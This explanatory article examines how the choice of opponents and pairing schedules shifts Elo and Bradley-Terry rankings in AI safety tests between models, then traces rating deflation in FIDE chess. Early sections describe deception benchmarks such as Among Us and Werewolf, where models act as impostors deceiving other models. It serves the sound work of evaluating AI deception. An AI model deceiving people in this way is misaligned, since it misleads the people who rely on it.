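# How the choice of opponents changes rankings in AI safety tests that pit models against each other

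## How matches between models become a rating

Some safety tests of AI systems score a model by its results against other models instead of its answers to a fixed list of questions. For example, one model tries to deceive and others try to catch it, or one attacks and another resists. Evaluators turn the wins and losses into ratings, usually with methods from chess, and use these to rank the models. Because every result involves an opponent, the ranking can depend on which opponents took part and how often each pair met.

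For example, *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) rates language models using the party game of the same name. In each game, two secret "impostors" try to eliminate five "crewmates" without being caught, while the crewmates try to finish their tasks and vote the impostors out. Eighteen models played 2,054 games. Each model received a "Deception Elo" for its games as an impostor and a "Detection Elo" for its games as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than the rest on deception.

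All the crewmates the impostors beat came from the same 18 models, selected from those popular in April 2025. The deception rating might have been different against other crewmates, such as newer models or one specially trained to spot lies. It is also unclear how well the rating measures deception, since it counts wins. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how far impostors misled the other players in a separate benchmark on the same game, and found a correlation of only 0.22 with a win-based impostor rating.

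### Why evaluators use such tests

Fixed question sets become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together, and too near the highest score yet reached, for the test to separate them reliably. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and keeping the test questions private made little difference.

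Games remain useful as tests for longer because the opponents improve along with the models. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) give this as a main reason for their platform, where language models play chess, poker and the hidden-role game Werewolf. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso likewise argue that games between several agents don't limit in advance how sophisticated deception can become.

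The other reason, specific to safety, is that testing deception or attack requires a second party, because whether a lie works depends on who hears it and whether an attack works depends on the defence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues propose the game Werewolf, which puts the same model on both sides, as a controlled setting for studying a model as both a deceiver and a safeguard against deceivers.

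The tradeoff is that a rating of 1600 has meaning only in relation to the opponents the model faced, unlike a score of 80 percent on a fixed question set, which refers to the same questions in any year.

### Pool, payoff matrix and pairing schedule

The opponent pool is the set of models, programs or people against which a test rates a model. The payoff matrix is the table of each entrant's win rate, or average score, against every other entrant. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of models, from 153 pairs for 18 models to 741 for 39. The pairing schedule is the record of how often each pair meets. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) call it the selection matrix in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*.

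Some tests spread matches across models much more evenly than others. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had every pair of models play 40 games of chess. Matches are spread far less evenly on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two randomly selected models and vote for one. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) analysed 244,978 Chatbot Arena match-ups, in which one model appeared 954 times and another 30,416 times.

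Some schedules are uneven by design. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of Game Arena, with 39 models and ten games, in which a program reduces the matches between two models once their order looks clear. This cut the total from 384,200 games to 147,015. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 95.6 percent of their allotted games, and pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5 percent.

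### The Elo update and the Bradley-Terry fit

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, keeps one number per player and adjusts it after each game. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the game the new rating of A is

R_A + K(S − E),

where S is the actual score (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and ½ for a draw where the game allows one) and K sets the size of the adjustment. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso start every model at 1500, use K = 32, and treat the average rating of the crewmates as the rating of the impostor's opponent.

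Suppose an impostor rated 1500 faces crewmates who average 1600. Its expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, and moves to 1520.5. If it loses, it drops 11.5 points to 1488.5. Against crewmates who average 1400, a win would add only 11.5 points. Elo thus corrects for the strength of the opposition, and the opening question is essentially whether that correction works.

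The formula can also be inverted to convert a win rate into a rating gap. A player who wins a share p of its games against an opponent should be rated 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) points above that opponent. A win rate of 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1, and since log10(3) is about 0.477, the gap is 191 points. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

The 1952 Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve. Each player has a strength θ, and the log-odds that A beats B equal θ_A − θ_B. Multiplying θ by about 174 converts it to Elo points. Elo updates the ratings one game at a time, while a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the games at once to find the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, describe the Elo update as a step of online gradient descent, which shifts the ratings slightly after each game in the direction that would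 have predicted that game better.

The batch fit suits language models better. Unlike a chess player, a fixed version of a model does not improve or decline over time, so there is no reason to give its latest games more weight. For this reason, Plomecka and colleagues periodically refit a Bradley-Terry model.

In the best Bradley-Terry fit, each model's expected number of wins in the games it played equals the number it won. The pool and the pairing schedule affect the rating through this expected total, which counts each opponent as many times as the model played it.

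### Only differences count

Adding 300 points to every rating leaves every expected score unchanged, because the formula uses only the gap between two players. Match results can therefore determine only the gaps between ratings, and evaluators have to set the level of the scale by convention. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model in their chess results to 0. *The Token Games* (2026), a contest in which models set each other puzzles, assigns 1000 to the model that comes first alphabetically. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is rated 933 on the chess scale of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues and 177 on the ten-game scale of Plomecka and colleagues, but this difference is not evidence of a decline.

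For the same reason, a rating can rise because the model improved or because the pool got weaker. If the organisers hold the opponents' average rating at 1500, a model that wins half its games against them will be rated about 1500. If weaker opponents then replace the strongest ones, with the average still held at 1500, and the unchanged model starts winning 64 percent of its games, its rating will climb to about 1600.

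When all players improve together, their ratings may not change. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied 3.9 million games of human chess from before and after strong neural-network engines became freely available. The share of draws, which is normally higher among stronger players, rose from about 24 to 28 percent, but the median rating barely changed (1951 before, 1928 after). They interpreted this as a sign that players at all levels had improved together.

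The usual precaution is an anchor, a fixed reference player or group that ties ratings from different times or pools to one scale. An anchor keeps the level of the scale steady, but the gaps between models can still change. Plomecka and colleagues anchor their ratings to the average of a group of models that stayed the same from one release to the next, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 310.6 to 283.6 as the pool grew from 23 models to 39. The new opponents may not account for the whole drop, because eight of the original models also replayed their games under revised software.

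### Transitive results need not be additive

If the Bradley-Terry model described the results exactly, new opponents would change the gaps between ratings only by chance. For ratings to reproduce the payoff matrix, it is not enough for results to be transitive, meaning that A tends to beat C whenever A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C. The results must also be additive, meaning that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C, because gaps on a single scale always add up this way.

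*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games that are transitive but not additive. In the one below, X beats each of the others 55 percent of the time, and Y beats Z 95 percent of the time. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry ratings when every pair plays equally often, with X set at 1500.

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Rating |
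|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 55% | 55% | 1500 |
| Y | 45% | – | 95% | 1577 |
| Z | 45% | 5% | – | 1345 |

X beats both Y and Z, so it should rank first, but the ratings put Y 77 points ahead of X. That gap implies that Y wins 61 percent of their games, when it actually wins 45 percent. The mismatch arises because the results against Z don't fit an additive scale. A 55 percent win rate corresponds to a 35-point lead and a 95 percent win rate to a 511-point lead, so X's lead over Y and Y's lead over Z should add up to 546 points. X would then beat Z 96 percent of the time, but it wins only 55 percent of those games. When every pair plays the same number of games, the fit ranks players by total wins, and Y has more than X because it almost always beats Z.

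Without Z in the pool, X leads Y by 35 points, although neither has changed. If these were games of deception and Z were especially easy for Y to deceive, the order of X and Y would depend on whether the organisers happened to enter Z. The pairing schedule can also change ratings. Hamilton and colleagues proved that whenever results are not additive, at least two schedules lead to different long-run ratings.

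Some results are not transitive. In a three-player cycle, such as rock-paper-scissors, each player tends to beat the next and the last tends to beat the first. If the three win rates are the same and every pair plays equally often, the fit gives all three the same rating and predicts even odds in every match.

### Three sources of error

A rating can mislead because it rests on too few games, because the pool does not resemble the opponents that matter, or because one number per model cannot describe the results. Playing more games fixes only the first problem.

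A model's rating becomes more precise as it plays more games. For a model that wins about half of n games against opponents of known strength, the standard error of its rating is roughly 347/√n points, which is 35 points after 100 games and 3.5 after 10,000. The Among Us test had 2,054 games with two impostors each, which, spread evenly over 18 models, is about 228 games as impostor per model. That gives a 95 percent margin of about 45 points either way. The real margin is probably wider because the crewmates' ratings are also uncertain.

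Updating ratings after each game also adds noise, because the final ratings depend on the order of the games. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 games between two models and then shuffled the order of the results. When one model won only slightly more than half the games, either model could finish with the higher rating, depending on the order. The ratings became stable only when averaged over 100 or more orderings. A Bradley-Terry fit avoids this problem because it ignores order.

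The usual error bars do not reflect a poor choice of opponents. Evaluators commonly compute these error bars by bootstrap, which means drawing repeated random samples from the games already played and refitting the ratings each time, so every sample contains the same opponents. Daynauth and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena's narrow interval, from 2.2 points below the rating to 2.3 above, does not guarantee how a model will do against opponents it has not met. Those opponents may be the ones that matter for safety, such as a determined human attacker or the monitoring system that a company runs. Evaluators can find out how a model does against them only by running games against them or close substitutes.

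There is good evidence that a single number per player does not fully describe real results. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, Go, tennis and Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models, and rejected it on all eight. For most of the datasets, they tested whether ratings from one part of the games could improve a Bradley-Terry fit to the rest. The ratings did improve the fit, which would not happen if the Bradley-Terry model were correct.

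The practical damage may often be small. In the same study, Elo predicted results about as well as more flexible methods, and Elo or a close relative did best on seven of the eight datasets. On the Chatbot Arena data, its average prediction error was 0.6607, against 0.6619 for a method that tracks a separate win rate for every pair. The authors attribute much of Elo's success to sparse data, since flexible methods need many games per player before their flexibility improves predictions. However, good average predictions do not guarantee a correct order. Tang and colleagues warn that under arbitrary matchmaking, Elo can fail to rank players consistently even when the underlying results are transitive.

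In the ten-game results of Plomecka and colleagues, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal ratings in the 23-model pool, at 247.0 and 243.3. Head to head, Opus 5 won at every board game except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and won the poker by 118 to 82. After 16 more models joined the pool, their ratings were 248.2 and 221.8. The revised software may again explain some of that change, but a shift of the whole scale cannot explain why the gap widened, because it would have moved both ratings equally.

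## What can be proved about ratings and opponents

If results are additive, every fixed pairing schedule that links all the players leads to the same ratings in the long run. Otherwise, the ratings can depend on the schedule.

### The final score under a fixed schedule

Hamilton and colleagues replace each win rate in the payoff matrix with its log-odds and call the result the advantage matrix. On the Elo scale, each entry is the rating gap that the win rate implies, such as 191 points for 75 percent and −191 for 25 percent. Results are additive if each player can be given a single rating so that every entry equals the first player's rating minus the second's.

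Ratings stop drifting when the gains and losses from Elo updates cancel out on average for every player i:

Σ_j Q_ij (P_ij − E_ij) = 0.

Here Q_ij is the probability that the next game is between i and j, P_ij is the true rate at which i beats j, and E_ij is the rate the ratings predict. Hamilton and colleagues call ratings that meet this condition a final Elo score. Actual ratings keep fluctuating around it because every game moves them a little. A Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited games under the same schedule meets the same condition, so the examples below apply to both methods.

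A fixed schedule has exactly one set of final scores, apart from adding the same number to every score, as long as the schedule is connected, meaning that a chain of opponents links every player to every other. If there were a second set, at least one of the players whose scores rise the most between the two would play someone whose score rises less. The second set would therefore predict more wins for that player than the first. But the player's true win rates are the same, so predicted wins cannot match true wins in both sets. The proof also assumes that no win rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent, since these correspond to infinite advantages.

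If two groups of players never meet, adding 300 points to everyone in one group changes no prediction for games within either group, so the results cannot determine how the groups compare. The problem is milder when the groups meet, but only rarely. According to *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024), how fast Elo ratings converge depends on how well the schedule connects the players, and convergence is no longer guaranteed when one group never plays the rest.

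The Elo system works well when its assumptions hold. In *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, Cortez and Tossounian (2024) proved that if results are additive and opponents are drawn uniformly at random, the ratings settle exponentially fast into a stable pattern of fluctuation. As K, the step size of the update, gets smaller, the ratings' average distance from the players' true strengths shrinks at least as fast as the square root of K.

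### The spanning-tree proof

In Theorem 4.1, Hamilton and colleagues prove that at least two schedules give different final scores when results are not additive. The proof uses spanning trees, which are schedules that connect all the players with the fewest possible pairs. With m players, a spanning tree has m − 1 pairs and no loops, so only one path of games connects any two players.

The final score on a spanning tree can be found by setting one player's rating to 0, giving each of its opponents the rating that matches their head-to-head win rate exactly, and continuing outwards along the tree. Because the tree has no loops, no two results can conflict, and the predicted win rate equals the true one for every pair that plays. The rating gap between any two players is the sum of the advantages along the path between them.

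If results are not additive, some pair of players is connected by two paths with different sums. Each path can be extended to a spanning tree, and using the two trees as schedules gives different rating gaps between the pair. If results are additive, all paths between two players have the same sum, so every connected schedule gives the same ratings.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75 percent of the time. If A meets B and B meets C, but A never meets C, A ends 191 points above B, and B ends 191 points above C. The 382-point gap between A and C implies that A would beat C 90 percent of the time, when A would actually win only 25 percent of the time. The table shows the final ratings for this schedule and five others, with the average set to 0.

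| Schedule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C never meet | +191 | 0 | −191 |
| A and B never meet | −191 | +191 | 0 |
| B and C never meet | 0 | −191 | +191 |
| A and C meet a tenth as often as the other pairs | +140 | 0 | −140 |
| A and C meet half as often as the other pairs | +44 | 0 | −44 |
| All pairs meet equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three schedules with a missing pair puts a different player first. In each one, the top player would usually lose to the bottom player, but they never meet. The next two rows show that the schedule can change the ranking even when every pair meets. Final scores change gradually with the schedule, so non-additive results have infinitely many possible final scores. Hamilton and colleagues call the set of these scores the game's "Elotope".

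### How clones change ratings

Adding a clone has the same effect as changing the schedule. Suppose a second copy of C joins the cycle and every pair plays equally often. A and B now each play a copy of C twice as often as they play each other. The Bradley-Terry fit gives B a rating of about +44, both copies of C 0, and A about −44. These ratings predict that B beats A 62 percent of the time, although A beats B 75 percent of the time.

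B comes first because it usually beats C, while A usually loses to C. If each pair plays once, B wins 1.75 games on average, each copy of C wins 1.5, and A wins 1.25. Adding more copies of C widens B's lead over A, which reaches about 281 points with ten copies.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give a more extreme example, a cycle in which each win rate is about 99 percent. They rate each player by its average log-odds against the pool. With one copy of each player, all three scores are 0. With a second copy of C, A scores −1.15 and B scores +1.15, which puts B about 400 Elo points above A even though A wins 99 percent of the games between them. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same table puts the players in the same order but gives a smaller gap of about 179 points. The gap is smaller because the fit matches numbers of wins instead of averaging log-odds, so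 lopsided results count for less.

Clones can also distort the gaps between players who have a clear order. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) consider three players where A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent and A beats C 90 percent. A Bradley-Terry fit predicts that A beats C 78 percent of the time. Lanctot and colleagues calculate that this prediction falls to 63 percent with ten copies of B in the pool, because A and C then play most of their games against B and have similar win rates in those games.

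Near duplicates can also have this effect. Lanctot and colleagues note that someone may add them to a pool deliberately, or they may enter because developers are testing variations of one design. Some rating methods are clone-invariant, including Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues designed to have this property.

### Wrong orders in transitive games

In the previous section's game of X, Y and Z, Elo put Y ahead of X, although the correct order has X ahead of Y. It is less surprising that a cycle's ranking depends on the schedule, because a cycle has no correct order.

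In the family of games that Bertrand and colleagues studied, X beats each of the others at a rate γ, and Y beats Z at a rate δ. When all pairs play equally often, the ratings rank players by total wins. X averages 2γ wins per round and Y averages 1 − γ + δ, so Y wrongly ranks first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. In other words, the order is wrong when Y's margin over Z, measured from 50 percent, is more than three times X's margin over the others. In the example, Y's margin was 45 percentage points and X's was 5. If γ and δ can each lie anywhere from 50 to 100 percent, the order is wrong for one sixth of the combinations, but never when X wins more than two thirds of its games.

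Tang and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry ratings rank players in the same order as their average win rates when all players face the same mix of opponents. This is because a player's predicted win rate against a fixed mix always rises with its rating. The result still holds if some players play more often than others, as long as who meets whom is otherwise random.

This gives a simple way to check whether changing the mix of opponents can reverse the order of two models. If one model does at least as well as the other against every opponent, adding copies of opponents cannot put it behind. If each does better than the other against some opponent, adding enough copies of the right opponent can put either one ahead. For example, if one model in a deception test is better at fooling careless crewmates and another is better at fooling suspicious ones, their order depends on how many of each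 kind the organisers enter.

The guarantee fails if players face different mixes of opponents. Tang and colleagues constructed a table of five players, numbered from strongest to weakest, in which a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60 percent of games, but the only pairs that play are 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and 3 and 5. Player 3 wins 99 percent of its games against player 5, while player 2 wins only 70 percent against player 4, who is barely better than player 5. Player 3 therefore finishes about 644 points above player 2.

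Error bars do not reveal the mistake. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and calculated bootstrap intervals using the procedure for Chatbot Arena. The interval for player 2 ran from about 125 to 203 points above player 5, and the interval for player 3 ran from about 726 to 813 points above player 5. Because these intervals do not overlap, an evaluator would confidently but wrongly rank player 3 above player 2.

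In transitive games without ties, transforming the win margins before fitting the ratings can restore the correct order. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, apply the function tanh(βx)/β to each pair's win margin x. With a large enough β, narrow and overwhelming victories count almost the same, so the fit in effect counts how many opponents each player beats, which gives the correct order in a transitive game. But a win rate of 51 percent then counts almost as much as one of 99 percent, so small errors in measuring close match-ups can affect the order more.

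Bertrand and colleagues instead give each player two numbers, a strength s and a consistency v. When the game is transitive, the log-odds that i beats j are v_i v_j (s_i − s_j). A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. This formula can reproduce the results of X, Y and Z exactly if X is given a low consistency.

They tested the method on payoff matrices from a range of games, hiding 20 percent of the results and predicting them from the rest. On average it predicted the hidden results better than Elo did. They also applied it to 4.7 million games between strong players on the chess site Lichess. Among pairs with more than 80 games against each other, the fitted pattern was fully transitive. The pattern for the computer game StarCraft II was less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

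### Splitting results into additive and cyclic parts

We can measure how far results are from being additive by splitting an advantage matrix into an additive part and a cyclic part. The mathematics comes from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), and Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to tournaments between AI agents.

Each player's rating is its average advantage over the whole pool, counting 0 for the player against itself. The additive part consists of the differences between these ratings, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting those differences from the advantage matrix. Balduzzi and colleagues showed that the cyclic part is zero, and one rating per player can reproduce all the win rates, exactly when A's advantage over B, B's over C and C's over A sum to zero for every three players A, B and C.

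In the 75 percent cycle, all three averages are 0, so the additive part is zero and the whole table is cyclic. Most tables have both parts. Hamilton and colleagues consider three players who choose only between rock and scissors, playing rock 75, 50 and 25 percent of the time, and who break ties with a coin flip. The first player beats the second 62.5 percent of the time, the second beats the third equally often, and the first beats the third 75 percent of the time. These results are transitive and nearly additive. The advantages are 89, 89 and 191 points, and the cyclic part is only about 4 points for each pair.

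A table can have a large cyclic part even if it contains no cycle of players who each beat the next. For X, Y and Z, the additive part puts Y 136 points ahead of X. To recover the true results, the cyclic part has to add 171 points to X's advantage over Y, to Y's over Z, and to Z's over X. It is called cyclic because these corrections go round in a circle, from X to Y to Z and back to X.

Hamilton and colleagues summarise the split in one number:

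I = (1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the additive part).

The size of each part is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, in natural log-odds. They call results predominantly transitive if I is below 1 and effectively intransitive if it is above 1. I is 0.37 for the rock-and-scissors players and 3.7 for the 75 percent cycle. It is 0.77 for X, Y and Z, so a value below 1 does not guarantee that Elo ranks the players correctly.

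Estimating this number takes many games, because it requires a win rate for every pair. In simulations, Hamilton and colleagues needed more than 1,000 games per pair for a precise value, though they got a rough indication with far fewer. For the 39 models in Game Arena, that would mean about 741,000 games, five times as many as its organisers ran across all ten types of game. With 40 games per pair, the sum of advantages around three evenly matched players has a standard error of about 95 points from sampling alone. A cycle as strong as the 75 percent one, where the sum is 573 points, would still be detectable, but subtler patterns would not.

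### When the schedule follows the ratings

The proofs about final scores assume a fixed schedule, but many organisers match players whose current ratings are close. This makes games more interesting and, for close pairs, gives more information about who is better. In seven of the eight datasets that Tang and colleagues studied, highly rated players tended to meet highly rated opponents. The correlation was 0.40 for online chess and 0.37 for Chatbot Arena.

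If the schedule depends on the ratings, the values the ratings are moving towards can change as the ratings do. One example is the 75 percent cycle with a rule that only players within 300 points of each other may meet. If all three ratings are equal, every pair may play, and the ratings tend to stay equal. But if A is at +191, B at 0 and C at −191, then A and C are too far apart to meet, and the expected results of the remaining games match these ratings exactly. The same is true of the orders that put B or C first. The rule therefore allows four different sets of final ratings, and early luck can affect which one the players reach.

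Pairing by rating can prevent ratings from converging even when results are additive. *Keeping Elo alive* (Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis, 2025) examines educational software that uses Elo to rate students and exercises against each other. When the software chose exercises according to current ratings and updated both sides, the ratings kept spreading apart.

*Tracking with (Un)Certainty* describes a simulation of this problem with 200 students and 50 exercises. The results followed an additive model, and each student received exercises that they had about a 50 percent chance of solving. All ratings started at 0. The spread of the ratings reached its true value after about 20 percent of the simulated games and then kept growing.

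A likely reason is that errors in the student and exercise ratings cancel out. A student whose rating is too high by chance tends to receive exercises with high ratings, some of which are also too high. The student then solves about half of them, as predicted, so neither error shows up in the results. Hamilton and colleagues link the failure to converge with their own finding that ratings depend on the schedule. That finding cannot explain this simulation, because with additive results every fixed connected schedule gives the same final score. The problem comes from using ratings that contain errors to choose opponents. Bolsinova and colleagues propose keeping two parallel sets of ratings, so that the choice of opponent no longer depends on the errors in the ratings being updated.

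*An Elo-type rating model for players and teams of variable strength* (2021) recounts a proof by the mathematicians Pierre-Emmanuel Jabin and Stéphane Junca that ratings converge to true strengths in a continuous version of Elo. The proof applies only if players can meet however far apart their ratings are, so it does not cover rules that match only players with similar ratings.

A Bradley-Terry fit to all the games avoids the growing spread because it recalculates the ratings from the full record. It still gives more weight to pairs that met more often, such as the closely rated models in Game Arena. If the results there are not additive, the final ratings will partly reflect how often each pair played.

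### How large the effects could be

Theorem 4.1 guarantees only that two schedules give different ratings, and the difference may be very small. In the rock-and-scissors example, the first player is rated 191 points above the third if they play each other and the second player plays only one of them. If they never meet and both play the second player instead, the gap is 177 points. A difference of 14 points would rarely matter. In the 75 percent cycle, the same change of schedule moves A from 191 points below C to 382 points above.

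The evidence on real systems is mixed. Tang and colleagues fitted two models to the Chatbot Arena votes: Bradley-Terry and a more flexible model that can represent cycles. Their best fits were almost equally good, which suggests that the cyclic part of those results is small. But Balduzzi and colleagues report a cycle among three Go programs for which Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three match-ups.

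Votes on chat answers may also be a poor guide to safety tests. Voters judge answers by broadly similar standards whoever the opponent is, whereas an attack may succeed only against a particular weakness. Evaluators cannot work out from theory how often attacks are this specific, so they have to measure the win rates for each pair of models, or rerun the ratings with different opponents and see how much they change.

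## Rating drift in human chess

Human chess has the longest record of what happens to ratings when the pool of players changes. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted the Elo system in 1970. According to Ghita, in *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, the first list had 592 players, all rated above 2200, and the December 2025 list had 528,064. As the pool grew, the same rating came to stand for a different level of skill. Chess players call this inflation if the rating stands for less skill than before, and deflation if it stands for more. *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) already had a section on managing deflation.

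### How newcomers take points from established players

If two players have the same K, one gains exactly the points the other loses, so the pool's average rating changes only when players join or leave. When a newcomer's first rating is too low, the points they gain as it rises to match their skill come from the other players.

Ghita gives the example of a player rated 1900 who meets a junior listed at 1500 but already playing at 1900 strength. For a gap of 400 points, FIDE's table gives the favourite an expected score of 92 percent. The two draw, which is a fair result between equals, and the established player, whose K is 20, loses 20 × (0.92 − 0.5) = 8.4 points. The established player is now slightly underrated too, so later opponents will tend to lose a fraction of a rating point more than they should, and over enough games the shortfall spreads through the pool.

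Suppose nine equally strong players are all rated 1500, and a tenth of the same strength joins at 1200. If everyone has the same K, all ten ratings settle around 1470, so the original nine each lose about 30 points without playing any worse. FIDE softens the effect by giving new players and most juniors a K of 40, so that they gain twice as much as an opponent with a K of 20 loses. In the example, the ratings would then settle around 1484. But two improving juniors usually both have a K of 40, so a game between them adds no points to the pool.

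The pairing schedule determines which players lose rating points to deflation first. Top grandmasters mostly play each other, so deflation takes longest to reach them. A player who often meets underrated juniors in open tournaments can therefore end up rated below an equally strong player who plays only in closed events.

### Comparing expected and actual scores

In 2023 FIDE asked the statistician Jeff Sonas to check its ratings. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) compared the scores that FIDE's table predicts at each rating gap with the actual scores in five years of standard games. The table predicts that a player rated 200 points above an opponent will score 76 percent, but such players scored only 68 percent, which is what the table predicts for a gap of about 130 points. With a K of 20, the favourite would lose about 16 points on average over ten such games.

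The error was large across the lower half of the scale. Against opponents rated about 1400, players rated near 1000 performed as if rated 1144, and players rated near 2000 performed as if rated 1731. A 1,000-point gap in rating corresponded to a gap of about 590 points in performance. Players in the middle, rated 1500 to 1700, did better than expected against stronger opponents and worse than expected against weaker ones. Sonas concluded that the whole scale was stretched, and that no single group was overrated or underrated.

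Improving juniors and declining older players could produce a similar pattern without any fault in the rating scale. After comments from the grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja, an earlier report also titled *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2023) looked only at games between players aged 20 to 38, whose average scores had matched expectations from 2015 to 2021. Players in this group rated below 2000 should have scored 25 or 26 percent against opponents from the next 200-point band up, but they scored 34 percent, so the true gaps were about 40 percent smaller than the listed ones. Another calculation put the excess in the listed gaps at 38 percent for this age group and 42 percent for all ages, which suggests that age explains little of it.

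Some of the excess would appear in any pool, because ratings contain chance errors. A player listed far above another is more likely to be overrated than underrated, so favourites tend to score less than their ratings predict. Sonas found that this shortfall had grown over about 15 years, which is consistent with drift, but a growing share of players with few games would also increase it.

First ratings give more direct evidence. From 2010 to 2013, 46 percent of new players entered with ratings between 1600 and 1899. Those who entered very low then tended to gain points and those who entered very high tended to lose them, and the two effects roughly cancelled. From 2015 on, far more players entered low, and the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199. These players gained the most points in their first 15 rated games, and those points came from established players.

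Sonas also found signs of deflation at the top. The number of players rated 2200 or higher stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 from 2010 onward, although the whole list grew much longer. The number rated 2600 or higher fell from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023. Sonas estimated that the system was missing about 110 million points.

A separate check supports the size of the correction Sonas proposed. The blog post *should these quantities be linear* (2023) fits a straight line to its author's own pre-pandemic data on players rated 2000 and above. Extended to the bottom of the scale, the line implies a shift of close to 400 points there. The post expresses reservations about how Sonas treats the pandemic, when most rated play stopped.

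### The March 2024 reform

On 1 March 2024 FIDE added 0.4 × (2000 − rating) points to every rating below 2000. A player at 1000 gained 400 points, and a player at 1500 gained 200. About 350,000 players, as many as 85 percent of the list, gained points, according to the Chess.com journalist TarjeiJS in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*. FIDE also raised the rating floor, the lowest rating it publishes, from 1000 to 1400.

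To keep newcomers' ratings from starting too low, FIDE now calculates a first rating as though the player had also drawn two games against opponents rated 1800. ChessBase India's *The new FIDE Rating and Title Regulations were approved* gives the text of this rule, which also caps first ratings at 2200.

Sonas estimated that the one-time increase would add about 70 million of the 110 million missing points. When he simulated applying the reform to ratings at the start of 2022, the gap between expected and actual scores over the next two years shrank by about two thirds. Much of the remaining gap persisted because the formula did not change ratings above 2000.

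The formula multiplies the rating gap between any two players below 2000 by 0.6 and keeps all players in the same order, so it cannot correct errors in that order. Otto Milvang, a Norwegian arbiter and member of FIDE's Technical Commission, objected on this basis. The average rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India, and Milvang wrote, "It is impossible to say if this difference is real or artificial." The formula moves players at these averages to 1882 and 1579, which shrinks the gap from 505 points to 303 whether the true difference in skill is 500 points or zero.

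Milvang also argued that a single increase would not fix the problem of underrated juniors, who would keep taking points from established players. The early data partly support this. In *FIDE rating changes*, Ghita (writing as vladchess, 2024) examined the first seven months after the reform. The average rating of players aged 20 to 38 fell by 3 points and that of older players by 7, a smaller decline than in earlier years. New players averaged 1571. Newcomers in 2023 averaged 1331, which the reform's formula converts to 1599, so new players seemed to be entering slightly lower than before on the new scale. Ghita admits that this comparison is rough.

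*FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) reported that by June 2025 the average FIDE rating was falling by about 1 point a month, while about 3,500 new players joined the list each month. This is weak evidence of deflation, because newcomers with low ratings reduce the average even if nobody else's rating changes. On a list of 480,000 players with an average of 1700, adding 3,500 players at 1571 would lower the average by 0.9 points. The same effect makes long-run averages hard to interpret. ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* shows the average FIDE rating dropping steeply as the federation lowered its entry threshold in stages from 2205 to 1000.

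Following players whose skill should be stable is more informative. The US federation's ratings committee tracks established players aged 35 to 45 who have been active for several years. According to US Chess (2024), their ratings deflated from the mid-1990s to 2000, then began to recover under a new system that adds points to the pool by giving a bonus to players who do much better than expected. The committee has since lowered the threshold for a bonus from 14 to 12, and Glickman's *US Chess Ratings* records a further cut to 10 in 2025. The US federation thus monitors and corrects deflation continually, whereas FIDE's increase was a single correction.

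### Pools that rarely meet

Games between players from different countries can partly answer Milvang's question. Ghita compared expected and actual scores in about 200,000 international games from 2025 and jointly estimated how far each federation's players performed above or below their ratings. Vietnamese players performed 101 points above their ratings, while Swiss and Austrian players performed 64 points below theirs. These figures imply that a Vietnamese player would score about 72 percent against an Austrian with the same rating.

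Such differences can persist because more than 80 percent of FIDE-rated games in 2025 were between players from the same federation. Games within a country show who is stronger there but not how its players compare with those elsewhere. The estimates may not apply to players who do not travel to tournaments, since those who do are not a random sample. Ghita's article also promotes the author's own book, which proposes a new rating system.

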